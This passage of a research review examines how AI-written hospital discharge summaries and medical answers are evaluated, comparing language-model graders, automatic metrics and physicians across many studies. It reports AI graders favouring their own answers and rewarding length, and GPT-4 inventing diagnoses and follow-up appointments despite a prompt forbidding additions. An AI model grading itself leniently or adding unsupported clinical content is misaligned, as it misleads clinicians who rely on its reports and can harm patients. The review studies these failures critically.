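Researchers had earlier hoped that cheaper measures could replace clinicians as graders. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, tested several such measures against clinicians' judgments. They trained LED, the older summarising model that Hegselmann's team also used, to summarise hospital stays at a New York medical centre. Six clinicians then compared 29 of its summaries, all for patients with HIV, with the notes from each stay.

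The clinicians labelled every medical concept and action, about 27 per summary, and found mistakes in 18% of them. Of all the concepts and actions, 11% had wrong details, 4% were not in the notes, and 3% were misleading because they left out a detail. The clinicians considered 57% of the wrong details critical, meaning they could harm the patient's treatment.

The best ready-made measure was BARTScore, which estimates how probable a sentence is given the notes. Its correlation with the share of faulty items in each sentence was 0.54. Versions trained on clinical text did slightly worse, at 0.52.

 

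Copying explains much of this. About 95% of the words in the model's summaries came from the notes, compared with 88% in the doctors' summaries. The ready-made measures gave high scores to copied text, which is usually faithful. But one summary copied "Rest - as per assessment" from an earlier note, although the patient had since become gravely ill. In the sentences with the least copying, the ready-made BARTScore's correlation fell to 0.30, while the versions trained on clinical text reached 0.42 and 0.43. None of the measures detected missing details well.

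The measures also worked best when given only the few most relevant sentences from the notes, whereas VeriFact's language model agreed with clinicians more often when given more evidence.

### Three facts and ten votes

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) replaces these measures with a narrow question that a language model can answer, namely whether the summary includes a given fact. The study used the records of 30 adults who had spent 2 to 14 days in Stanford's hospital. For each patient, at least one senior physician read the original discharge summary and chose three facts that a good summary must include. The physicians could start from a language model's suggestions. Of the 90 facts, 46 concerned a diagnosis, 36 a change in treatment, five a follow-up action and three something else.

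Ten language models then read each new summary, voted on whether it contained each fact, and briefly justified their votes. The majority vote determined the result. In a second vote, the models judged whether the summary contradicted the fact.

In this invented example, a man has a blood clot in his lung, and a model's draft reads: "Admitted with a pulmonary embolism. Started on apixaban. Will follow up with his family doctor."

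| Key fact | Ten models: present–absent | Seven physicians: present–absent |
|---|---|---|
| He had a new clot in the lung | 10–0 | 7–0 |
| Doctors replaced fondaparinux, a blood thinner, with apixaban | 4–6 | 4–3 |
| He needs a CT scan in three months for a spot on his lung | 1–9 | 0–7 |

The draft scores 33% because the models, by majority vote, found one of the three facts in it. The physicians' majority vote found two, which would make the score 67%. The two votes differ only on the second fact. A ten-member jury can also tie, which an odd number of models would prevent.

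The second fact resembles a real case from the study, in which a summary described a switch from fondaparinux to apixaban as the start of treatment. The jury flagged this as a contradiction. The next doctor needs to know that the patient was already taking a blood thinner and why it changed.

### Testing the jury against seven physicians

To validate the jury, seven physicians independently judged the same facts in 60 summaries. GPT-4o wrote half of the summaries and DeepSeek-R1 the other half, each drafting a summary from two notes and then revising it with each of the others. The physicians' majority vote served as the correct answer. For the human baseline, the team compared each physician with the majority of the other six and averaged the results. This is a fairer comparison than VeriFact's because it measures both the jury and the individual physicians against a majority.

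| Model that wrote the summaries | Jury's kappa | Average physician's kappa | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.15 (−0.01 to 0.29) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.75 | about 0.73 | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.15) |

The jury found about 65% of the key facts in GPT-4o's summaries. If the physicians found a similar share, chance agreement would be 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, and a kappa of 0.81 would mean that the jury and the panel agreed on 91% of the 90 facts (0.545 + 0.81 × 0.455). The jury would then have differed from the panel on about 8 facts, and the average physician would have differed from it on 13 or 14.

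The team tested for *non-inferiority*, meaning that the jury is not worse than a physician by more than a margin set in advance, here a kappa of 0.10. The test starts from the assumption that the jury is worse by at least that much, and rejects this assumption if the data make it improbable. A grader can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than a physician.

The paper reports P < 0.001 for both sets of summaries. This fits the interval for GPT-4o but not the one for DeepSeek-R1, which extends below −0.10. If that interval is right, a normal approximation gives a P value of about 0.035. The jury would still pass at the usual 5% level, but the evidence would be much weaker.

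A cheaper jury of three models also passed on GPT-4o's summaries. The evidence is nevertheless limited to 30 patients on one hospital service.

### Errors that a list of key facts cannot reveal

Suppose the draft about the man with the clot also says he has no allergies, although his notes record a severe reaction to penicillin. None of the three facts concerns allergies, so the score stays at 33%. The vote on contradictions doesn't catch the error either, because it compares the draft only with those facts.

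MedFactEval can also understate or miss omissions. Only five of the 90 facts are follow-up actions, so a model that left out every follow-up plan would lose less than six percentage points. The team acknowledges that the method misses the omission of facts nobody listed, and recommends using it alongside broader evaluations. VeriFact, which checks the statements a summary does contain, would complement it well.

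As with the MIMIC-III hospital courses, some facts the models appeared to omit may not have been in the notes they were given, because the physicians took the facts from the doctor's discharge summary and the models wrote from earlier notes. Checking that each fact appears in those earlier notes before adding it to the list would solve this.

A single vote can also hide a partial error. One of the study's facts combines treatment to prevent blood clots with anaemia at a specific haemoglobin level. If a summary included the treatment but omitted the anaemia, graders could reasonably disagree on how to vote.

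The jury found contradictions at rates of 10% to 25%, depending on the system that wrote the summaries. After a manual review, the team attributed these rates to the jury's sensitivity to subtle inconsistencies. But the seven physicians judged only whether facts were present, so the kappas above don't measure how reliably the jury detects contradictions.

### Rating a whole summary

The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, or PDSQI-9, is a nine-item rubric for rating clinical summaries. Its items are the same for every patient, so nobody has to choose key facts first. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford and colleagues had language models apply the rubric. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed best with human raters, with an intraclass correlation of 0.818, and took 22 seconds per evaluation. The median difference between its scores and the humans'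 was 0, so its scores were not generally higher or lower.

Models designed to reason before answering did better than other models, including ones trained for the task, and better than groups of models working together. The graders were also reliable on a second task, summarising patients' problems.

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) also found that a model grader agreed closely with physicians about a model's answers to patients' questions about procedures. It recommends using such graders to screen large numbers of answers and to choose which ones people should review, but warns against treating them as a replacement for physicians.

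Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, argue that researchers should validate a grader separately on every criterion, because an overall figure can hide weak agreement on one item, such as safety.

### Why matching clinicians is a low bar

MedHELM, a large set of medical tests by Bedi and colleagues, uses a jury of models to rate answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The jury's ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians' ratings, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. This does not necessarily mean that the jury is at least as accurate as a clinician.

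A grader can agree with doctors more often than they agree with each other and still be wrong about nearly one answer in five. Suppose doctors give the right yes-or-no verdict on 80% of answers and make their mistakes independently. Two doctors will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A grader that is right on 82% of answers will agree with a doctor on 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 69%. A flawless grader would agree with each doctor 80% of the time.

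The example assumes that mistakes are independent. If the grader and the doctors overlook the same drug interaction, their agreement rises without making the patient safer. A grader could also agree with doctors by rewarding something that tends to accompany quality, such as length. In MedHELM's comparison, BERTScore's agreement with the clinicians was 0.44, also above the clinicians' agreement with each other, 0.43, even though BERTScore can miss the difference between "evidence" and "no evidence" of a clot.

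Low agreement is equally hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues point out that a model may disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the truth. Agreement figures can't show whether it is, so researchers could instead plant known errors in good summaries and count how many the model graders and the clinicians each find.

### Five graders and eleven criteria

Williams and colleagues reported less favourable results in July 2026. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote questions of the kind they would ask a doctor, and clinicians and five language models answered them. Six other Rwandan clinicians rated about 3,000 answers to 524 of the questions, scoring each from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria adapted from the Med-PaLM 2 study. Pairs of raters discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. Five model graders received the same rubric and four examples of human scoring.

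A grader counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs. In the last column of the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that longer answers tended to get higher scores.

| Grader | Criteria with equivalent scores, of 11 | Odds ratio for length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | 1.11 |
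| GPT-5 | 2 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | 1.98 |
| Clinicians | | 1.20 |

Gemini was more lenient than the clinicians on eight criteria and GPT-5 was harsher on eight. Claude matched the clinicians on four criteria, but the test compares averages, so a match doesn't show that they gave individual answers similar scores. If clinicians gave two answers 5 and 1, and a grader gave them 1 and 5, both averages would be 3 even though the grader was wrong about each answer. Agreement on individual answers was low, with an average kappa of 0.22 between models and clinicians, 0.32 between clinicians and 0.53 between models.

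Length can have a large effect on scores. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of scoring 4 or more. If it were one standard deviation longer, an odds ratio of 3.38 would raise that chance to 77% (3.38/4.38), while the clinicians' odds ratio of 1.20 would raise it to 55%. The graders' prompt included an instruction to ignore length. Part of the effect may be justified, since longer answers can omit less, but most of the graders were also too lenient about irrelevant content.

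The clinicians, for their part, had 2.65 times the odds of giving a higher score when a human had written the answer. Williams and colleagues call this a bias, though local doctors' answers may also have suited Rwandan clinics better.

### When a jury helps

Combining graders helped only a little. A jury that gave all five models equal weight was equivalent to the clinicians on one criterion, which was fewer than Claude achieved alone. The best weighting was equivalent on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen the weights to fit the same clinicians' scores, so it might do worse on new answers.

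A jury can correct mistakes that its members make independently. If three models are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. On demographic bias, nearly all the graders gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw problems in some. When all five graders give a perfect score, weighting them differently can't lower the result.

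The type of question probably matters too. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 of the yes-or-no HealthBench criteria it was tested on, and MedFactEval's questions are similarly narrow. But the question "Does this answer understand the local context?" requires knowledge of Rwandan clinics that the rubric doesn't supply. Williams and colleagues suggest that adding local guidelines to the prompt might narrow the gap. In Croxford's results, models also agreed well with people on broader ratings, so the type of question is only part of the explanation.

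Other evidence from real cases is consistent with the Rwandan study. Bokov and colleagues cite a multicentre study by Shi and colleagues (2026) in which more than 400 physicians rated models' work on real, de-identified cases. The physicians' ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI graders.

### Grading one's own answers and declining to grade

Bokov and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to grade reports that eight models, including itself, wrote on difficult published cases. GPT-OSS-120B came second. For treatment plans in one of the two report formats, it gave its own reports 3 out of 3 every time it scored them, while the average across all eight models was 2.44. Its plans may have been excellent, but nobody can tell from these scores, and the paper lists self-grading among its limitations.

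Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, measured how much model graders favor their own answers. Five models gave short answers to 3,800 questions from German medical students' flashcards. Ten physicians and nine model graders, including the five that had answered, marked the answers as correct or incorrect. Four of the five accepted their own answers more often than graders from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, a small Qwen model, accepted its own answers 4 points less often than those graders did.

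These figures may overstate favouritism, because a grader that accepts 10 points more of everyone's answers would also accept 10 points more of its own. Subtracting each grader's leniency towards other models' answers would separate favouritism from general leniency. Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues also found in *Who Judges the Judge?* that graders' judgments of French medical answers varied with the source of the answer. This is a concern for MedFactEval's three-model jury, because one member, DeepSeek-R1, also wrote half of the summaries in the validation study.

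Overall agreement in the German study was good. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 for the average physician. The best combination of five graders scored only 0.001 higher than Gemini.

But physicians could also decline to judge an answer outside their expertise, and the median rate at which they did so rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine graders declined at most 0.51% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash never did in 19,000 judgments. The agreement figures leave out declined judgments, so they don't show how reliable a grader is on answers that physicians declined to judge.

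### Matching the reference's words

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice questions into open ones and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to compare models' answers with the official answers. Medical experts also graded a sample of 743 answers. The kappa between DeepSeek's grades and the experts' was 0.649, which the paper describes as substantial agreement but not equivalence.

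The experts accepted 220 answers and the grader accepted 270. Together with the kappa, these totals imply about 116 disagreements. In about 83 of them, the grader accepted an answer that the experts had rejected, and in about 33 it rejected an answer that they had accepted. The experts had therefore rejected roughly three in ten of the answers that the grader accepted.

A senior physician reviewed 74 disagreements between the experts and the grader. Some answers contained the expected phrase but added something false, and others used medical terms that don't exist, such as hybrids of Polish and English. The experts paid attention to errors that mattered clinically or linguistically, while the grader relied more on how closely the wording matched the official answer.

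A grader could make the same mistake with key facts. A draft stating that doctors "considered replacing fondaparinux with apixaban" contains nearly all the words of the second fact in the earlier example, but considering the change doesn't mean they made it.

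## Discharge summaries in hospitals: comparing drafts with what doctors actually wrote

A hospital considering letting a model draft its discharge summaries needs to know whether the drafts would be worse than what its doctors write now. A list of key facts like MedFactEval's can't be used to find out, because physicians choose the facts after reading the doctor's own summary, so that summary would score close to 100%. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked 22 physicians to judge doctors' narratives alongside GPT-4 Turbo's without knowing which was which.

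### One hundred stays in San Francisco

The team randomly picked 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco, between 2019 and 2022. They excluded patients who died or moved between specialties, and stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes, so the most complicated cases are missing. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the notes written before discharge, including the ward notes that MIMIC-III lacks.

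For each stay, two hospitalists from a group of 14 read the notes and listed three kinds of error in both narratives. Inaccuracies conflict with the notes, hallucinations add something the notes don't contain, and omissions leave out something relevant. Three primary care physicians and five doctors from skilled nursing facilities, who receive discharge summaries in their work, also rated the narratives but did not check them for errors.

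| Average per narrative | Physicians | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, 1–5 | 3.77 | 3.67 |
| Comprehensiveness, 1–5 | 4.13 | 3.72 |
| Concision, 1–5 | 3.70 | 4.01 |
| Coherence, 1–5 | 4.01 | 4.16 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Omissions | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| Hallucinations | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| All errors | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Potential harm of the whole narrative, 0–7 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

The differences in overall quality and hallucinations are not statistically significant, but the other differences are. GPT-4 Turbo made about one more error per narrative than the doctors, mostly omissions. Williams and colleagues suggest that a prompt asking for more detail could reduce the omissions but make the narratives somewhat less concise.

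As with the MIMIC-III hospital courses, reviewers could count something a doctor had learned at the bedside as a hallucination, so the comparison is somewhat biased against the doctors.

The reviewers also scored the potential harm of each error, and the averages were almost identical, at 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for the doctors. But the model's narratives contained more errors, an average of 2.91 compared with 1.82, so their total potential harm was higher, at 3.9 points per narrative (2.91 × 1.35) compared with 2.4 for the doctors' (1.82 × 1.34). Six of the model's errors and five of the doctors' could have led to permanent harm, and ten of those eleven were omissions.

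### Whether the reviewers really had no preference

The paper concludes that reviewers preferred the two kinds of narrative equally. The counts suggest something slightly different.

| Reviewers | Preferred the doctor's | Preferred the model's | No preference | Quality, doctor's | Quality, model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalists | 104 | 64 | 32 | 4.04 | 3.76 |
| Primary care physicians | 39 | 28 | 8 | 3.29 | 3.17 |
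| Nursing facility physicians | 52 | 51 | 22 | 3.67 | 3.89 |
| All | 195 | 143 | 62 | 3.77 | 3.67 |

The conclusion rests on a chi-squared test with a statistic of 5.2 and a P value of 0.27. The counts in the table give exactly this result if the test compares the three groups of reviewers with each other. In that case, the test found no clear difference in preferences between the groups, but it does not show that the preferences were evenly split.

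Reviewers preferred the doctors' narratives in 195 of the 338 verdicts that weren't ties, or 58%. Four reviewers judged each stay, so the verdicts were not independent. If they had been, a lead this large in either direction would arise by chance in about 1 in 200 studies. If the four reviewers had always agreed, it would arise in about 1 in 6 (P ≈ 0.16). Reviewers probably preferred the doctors' narratives slightly, but the evidence isn't strong.

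The hospitalists rated the doctors' narratives significantly higher, while the nursing facility physicians leaned towards the model's. The hospitalists had just compared both texts with the notes, so they knew what was missing. A nursing facility physician is a better judge of whether a summary is easy to use, but can't tell from the summary alone that a diagnosis was left out. The hospitalists may also have liked a style that resembled their own.

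Automatic scores were of little help. The team measured how similar the model's narrative was to the doctor's by comparing lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The similarity was high, but it was also high when they substituted a doctor's narrative about a different patient. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the model's notes scored higher than physicians' notes on ROUGE-2 (0.322 compared with 0.088) and on an automatic measure of consistency with the source, but clinicians rated the physicians' notes higher, including on safety.

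### An emergency department study without a rival text

GPT-4 looks much worse in another study from the same university. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had the model summarise 100 visits by patients who then went home. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary. They found inaccuracies in 10% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and omissions in 47%. 33% of the summaries had none of these errors, compared with 10% of GPT-3.5's.

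*Shimo Lab at "Discharge Me!"* cites the 33% figure, but it isn't evidence about long records, because each summary came from a single doctor's note. The notes had a median length of about 800 words.

Some of the errors also came from how the researchers prepared the data. De-identification software had blanked out parts of the notes, sometimes including the diagnosis, and GPT-4 filled in the blanks even though its prompt forbade additions. This caused 15 of the 48 hallucinations, including the most dangerous one, in which the model attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. A hospital running the model on its own records would not have these blanks.

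Many of the other hallucinations were about care after the visit. In 11 cases, GPT-4 described follow-up with outpatient specialists that the note did not mention, and in seven it added warnings about when to return. Without the errors about blanks, return warnings and follow-up instructions, 47% of the summaries would have been error-free. Williams, Bains and colleagues note that the added advice was often appropriate. Standard advice to come back with a fever may well be harmless, but a patient who reads about a rheumatology appointment that was never arranged may wait for a call about it.

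### Why an error count and a comparison give different impressions

The reviewers' categorised comments in the emergency department study add up to 122 errors, or 1.22 per summary. The San Francisco hospitalists' own narratives had 1.82 each. The model in the emergency department study therefore made fewer errors per document than the San Francisco doctors, even though the emergency department study sounds discouraging about models and the San Francisco study sounds reassuring.

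Summarising one note is much easier than summarising a stay of several days, so the two numbers don't show that GPT-4 writes better than hospitalists. However, they show how much it matters whether errors are reported as an average per narrative or as the share of narratives with any. If the doctors' 1.82 errors per narrative had been scattered at random, e^(−1.82), or 16%, of the narratives would have had none. The standard deviation of 1.94 suggests that errors were concentrated in some narratives, which would raise that share to roughly 30%. A paper that examined only the doctors could have reported that about seven in ten of their narratives contained an error.

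Comparing a model's draft with the doctor's summary supplies the missing context, but it can make poor work look acceptable. If both omit a scan that the patient needs, the result is a tie. Reviewers who give one overall rating may also score a summary highly for clear writing despite a missing fact, which a count of omissions would include.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* evaluates a tool built into a Dutch hospital's record system. In April 2025, eight blinded clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, each with one written by the model and one by a physician. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both. A hospital that looked only at the total scores would have missed that both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 279 cases but the model's in only 249, and that they rejected nine of the model's summaries.

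### Twelve percent of what?

Differences in the denominator can mislead even more. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on Bodanki, Capone and colleagues' study of IP Insights, a summarising tool from the record software company Epic. A seven-hospital system had used the tool to produce 706 summaries. An automatic detector split 671 of them into 40,452 small claims and flagged 11.79% of the claims as hallucinated.

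The 12% is therefore a share of claims, not of summaries or of occasions when a doctor used the tool. The average summary contained 60 claims, of which about seven were flagged. Unless the flags were concentrated in a few summaries, most summaries contained at least one.

The 42% in the emergency department study is probably a much better result, though it sounds worse. GPT-4's summaries had a median of 235 words. If they contained about one claim for every six words, as Llama 3.1's text did in VeriFact-BHC, there would be about 40 claims per summary, or 4,000 in all, and the 48 hallucinations would be 1.2% of them.

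The 12% figure is also less precise than it looks. The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of claims in a validation set, but that set had only 295 claims from five summaries. At a similar error rate in the main sample, the true figure would be near 9% if all the errors were false alarms and near 15% if they were all missed hallucinations.

Omissions may be the larger problem with this tool, because it used on average only 5.8% of the available notes. Many of the unused notes could have been old or repetitive, so it didn't necessarily miss 94% of the important information, but a hallucination rate doesn't measure omissions. When the researchers had the tool summarise the same record again, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so checking one draft gives limited assurance about the next.

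### Grading the harm an error could do

Counting errors gives a missing allergy the same weight as a missing normal test result, so researchers also grade how much harm each error could do. Both San Francisco studies adapted the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality scale that the Med-PaLM graders used. A score of 0 means no potential for harm, 1 means passing distress or discomfort, 2 means extra treatment, 3 means temporary injury, 4 means permanent harm, and 7, the highest score, means death.

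In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) classify errors by type and separately assess the clinical harm they could cause. The team works at Tortus AI, a London company, and designed the framework to improve the company's own system for summarising consultations. The framework also sets out how to compare successive versions of the system, so a developer who changes a prompt can see whether the change removed the dangerous errors or only the trivial ones.

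The emergency department study shows why the two questions need separate answers. One summary omitted a concern about a Tylenol overdose, and another omitted a positive urine test for cocaine, which the reviewer called "not extremely relevant". Reviewers in both San Francisco studies considered omissions more harmful on average than hallucinations, although hallucinations get most of the attention in discussions of language models. In the emergency department study, the average harm score was 0.42 for hallucinations and 0.67 for omissions. For GPT-4 Turbo's hospital narratives, the averages were 1.00 and 1.65.

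Averaging such scores can hide the most serious errors. If 99 summaries are harmless and one could kill the patient, the average score is 0.07. If 100 summaries could each cause brief discomfort, the average is 1, yet almost anyone would choose the second set. The emergency department study's average of 0.57 per error includes the imaginary stroke, which scored 6. The share of summaries above a threshold and a description of the worst cases are more informative than an average.

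As in the Med-PaLM studies, the scores measure only potential harm, because the graders couldn't know who would act on an error. One emergency physician scored all the errors in the emergency department study, so it is unknown whether another physician would have scored them differently.

### London, Stony Brook and newer models

*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes the largest comparison so far, which covers five sites in London. Reviewers compared 649 summaries by clinicians and 645 by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with the patients' full records. The review was retrospective, covering admissions from September 2022 to September 2023, so no patient's care depended on the drafts. The median stay was three days.

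| Result | Clinicians | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score of 3 or more for missing or wrong information | 45.1% | 26.2% |
| Harm score of 3 or more for requested actions and plans | 51.5% | 26.8% |

Reviewers were also 22.2 percentage points more likely to approve the model's summaries with few or no edits. Although GPT-4o mini is a small, cheap model, it compared better with clinicians in London than GPT-4 Turbo had with hospitalists in San Francisco. Clinicians helped design GPT-4o mini's prompt, which may have reduced omissions.

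Another likely reason is that the doctors' summaries in London were worse, or that the reviewers there were stricter. In San Francisco, the doctors' narratives had an average harm score of 0.36, and none scored 4 or more. If the London team used the same scale, the clinicians' average there must have been at least 0.451 × 3 = 1.35. So neither a model's lead over doctors at one hospital nor raw harm scores can show how it would compare with doctors at another.

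At Stony Brook University in New York, researchers tested the more recent GPT-5.2 on 60 long hospital stays, which most earlier studies had excluded. *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* (Spangler, 2026) reports that physician reviewers preferred the model's summaries 95% of the time and found fewer clinically relevant omissions in them than in the doctors' summaries. The San Francisco study found the opposite on omissions. The difference could come from the newer model or from the longer stays, which give doctors more to remember, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

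Although the reviewers overwhelmingly preferred the model's summaries, they saw no significant difference in how likely or severe any harm would be. The model's summaries may have been easier to read but no safer, or they may have been safer and 60 cases were too few to show it.

### What doctors change and what they miss

In all of these comparisons, reviewers judged, or may have judged, drafts that no doctor had corrected. In practice a doctor edits and signs the draft, so the edited version is the one that matters to the patient. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), Small, Austrian and colleagues studied this editing step at NYU Langone Health in New York.

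One study used 100 general medicine admissions of four to eight days. For each one, a tool built into Epic's record software wrote a hospital course using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents edited both this draft and the hospital course written by the patient's own clinicians, without knowing which was which. To imitate a busy ward, the study gave them ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to edit. Eight senior physicians compared the edited versions.

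The residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the clinicians'. Small and colleagues calculated these figures by dividing the *Levenshtein distance* (the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another) by the length of the longer version. The model's drafts were longer, and the number of characters changed did not differ significantly (617 for the model's drafts and 782 for the clinicians').

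The measure also doesn't account for meaning. Changing "stop warfarin" to "start warfarin" takes three character changes, while rewriting a clumsy but harmless sentence can take 80. The residents also edited towards a written quality standard. The research team had spent six weeks adjusting the model's prompt to fit that standard, whereas the clinicians had written their text during ordinary care. Because of that difference alone, the model's drafts would probably have needed less editing.

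The senior physicians rated the model's edited drafts as more complete than the clinicians' versions. But in 52 of 200 evaluations they thought the clinicians' version had fewer invented or mistaken statements, while in 19 they thought the model's did, and in 129 they saw no difference. Most of the differences were slight. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that a model's draft may lead hurried doctors to make more documentation errors. Nobody rated the drafts before editing, so it is unclear how many errors the residents removed. The residents had not treated these patients, and a doctor who had might have noticed more errors. Since the study, Epic's tool has begun citing the notes, which should make checking faster.

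*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department in which researchers counted errors before and after review. They assigned 153 children to discharge documents either assembled from a standard template or drafted by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with model drafts.

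| Error in the model's drafts | Number | Corrected by doctors | Left in the final document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 |

The doctors had treated the children, so they could recognise a statement they had never made. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it replaces something that was in the note. In a child's record, "CP" can mean chest pain or cerebral palsy, and "history of cerebral palsy" looks normal to someone skimming the draft.

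Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that tracked only how often they did so would have concluded that they were checking carefully. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies left in the final records as seriously consequential. Families understood the documents about equally well in both groups.

### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare harm

Like the Med-PaLM tests, these studies are small enough to miss rare harms. The same calculation, turned round, gives the highest rate of harm that is still compatible with finding none. If a fraction *p* of summaries would cause serious harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the limit at 95% confidence:

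*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 cases, that is 1 − 0.05^0.01 = 2.95%. A handy approximation is 3/*n*.

| Cases, none with serious harm | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 58 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* developed a prompting system at Imperial College Healthcare, a network of five hospitals in northwest London, using 43 cases, and tested it on nine others, the number in the first row. Nine cases are enough to find out whether a template works, but too few to find out whether it is safe. The second row is the paediatric trial's 58 model drafts.

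If 3% of summaries were seriously harmful, a hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year would produce 600 of them, yet about one in 20 random samples of 100 summaries would contain none. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 summaries, none of them seriously harmful. Researchers comparing a model with doctors would need about 23,500 summaries from each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 2 in 1,000.

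These figures assume that reviewers notice every harmful error. If they noticed only 6 in 22, as the paediatric doctors did with abbreviations, they could find no harmful errors in 100 cases even if the true rate were about 11%. Research reviewers who are looking for errors should do better, but they will still miss some.

The cases also have to be representative. Stanford University (2026) describes a ten-week pilot on a 24-bed unit whose patients were less seriously ill than many. Every morning, 11 physicians received emailed drafts from MedAgentBrief, a model-based system from the same paper as MedFactEval, and could use or ignore them. Physicians used its text for 219 of 384 discharges. They gave feedback on 100 summaries, rated 88 as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm, and reported no severe harm.

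By the formula, the rate of severe harm could still have been as high as 3%. The uncertainty is greater than that, because the physicians gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't. If they didn't use the worst drafts, most of those are missing from the sample. This gap matters less for patients than for judging the model, since an unused draft can't mislead the next doctor.

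### What outcome data would add

All the harm scores above are guesses about what might happen. Outcome data would show whether a patient actually restarted a drug that the hospital had stopped, missed a scan that the doctor had ordered, or returned to the hospital within a month. They would also help check statements that the notes don't support. For example, if a summary contains a follow-up plan that no note mentions, the outpatient clinic's records can show whether the appointment existed.

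Reviewers who compare two finished summaries can't detect some benefits that would show up in patient outcomes. In the research that Williams, Bains and colleagues cite, patients without a summary had a 79% higher rate of readmission within seven days. This is only an association, and missing summaries may be more common where care is worse in other ways. But if drafts helped doctors finish summaries on time, patients might do better even if the text was no better.

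The drafts might also reduce doctors' burnout. *MedAgentBrief* reports that physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 4 in the Stanford pilot, although their perceived workload did not change significantly. The pilot had no control group and only ten physicians completed both surveys, so something other than the drafts could have caused the fall.

To attribute an outcome to the drafts, a hospital would have to randomly assign patients or wards to get drafts or not, and follow everyone, including patients whose doctors ignored the draft. Readmissions are easy to count, but no summary could prevent most of them. If drafts lowered the readmission rate from 15% to 14%, a trial would need roughly 19,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A summary can affect medication errors after discharge more directly, so a smaller trial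 might be enough to measure those, but someone would have to contact the patients and check what they were taking.
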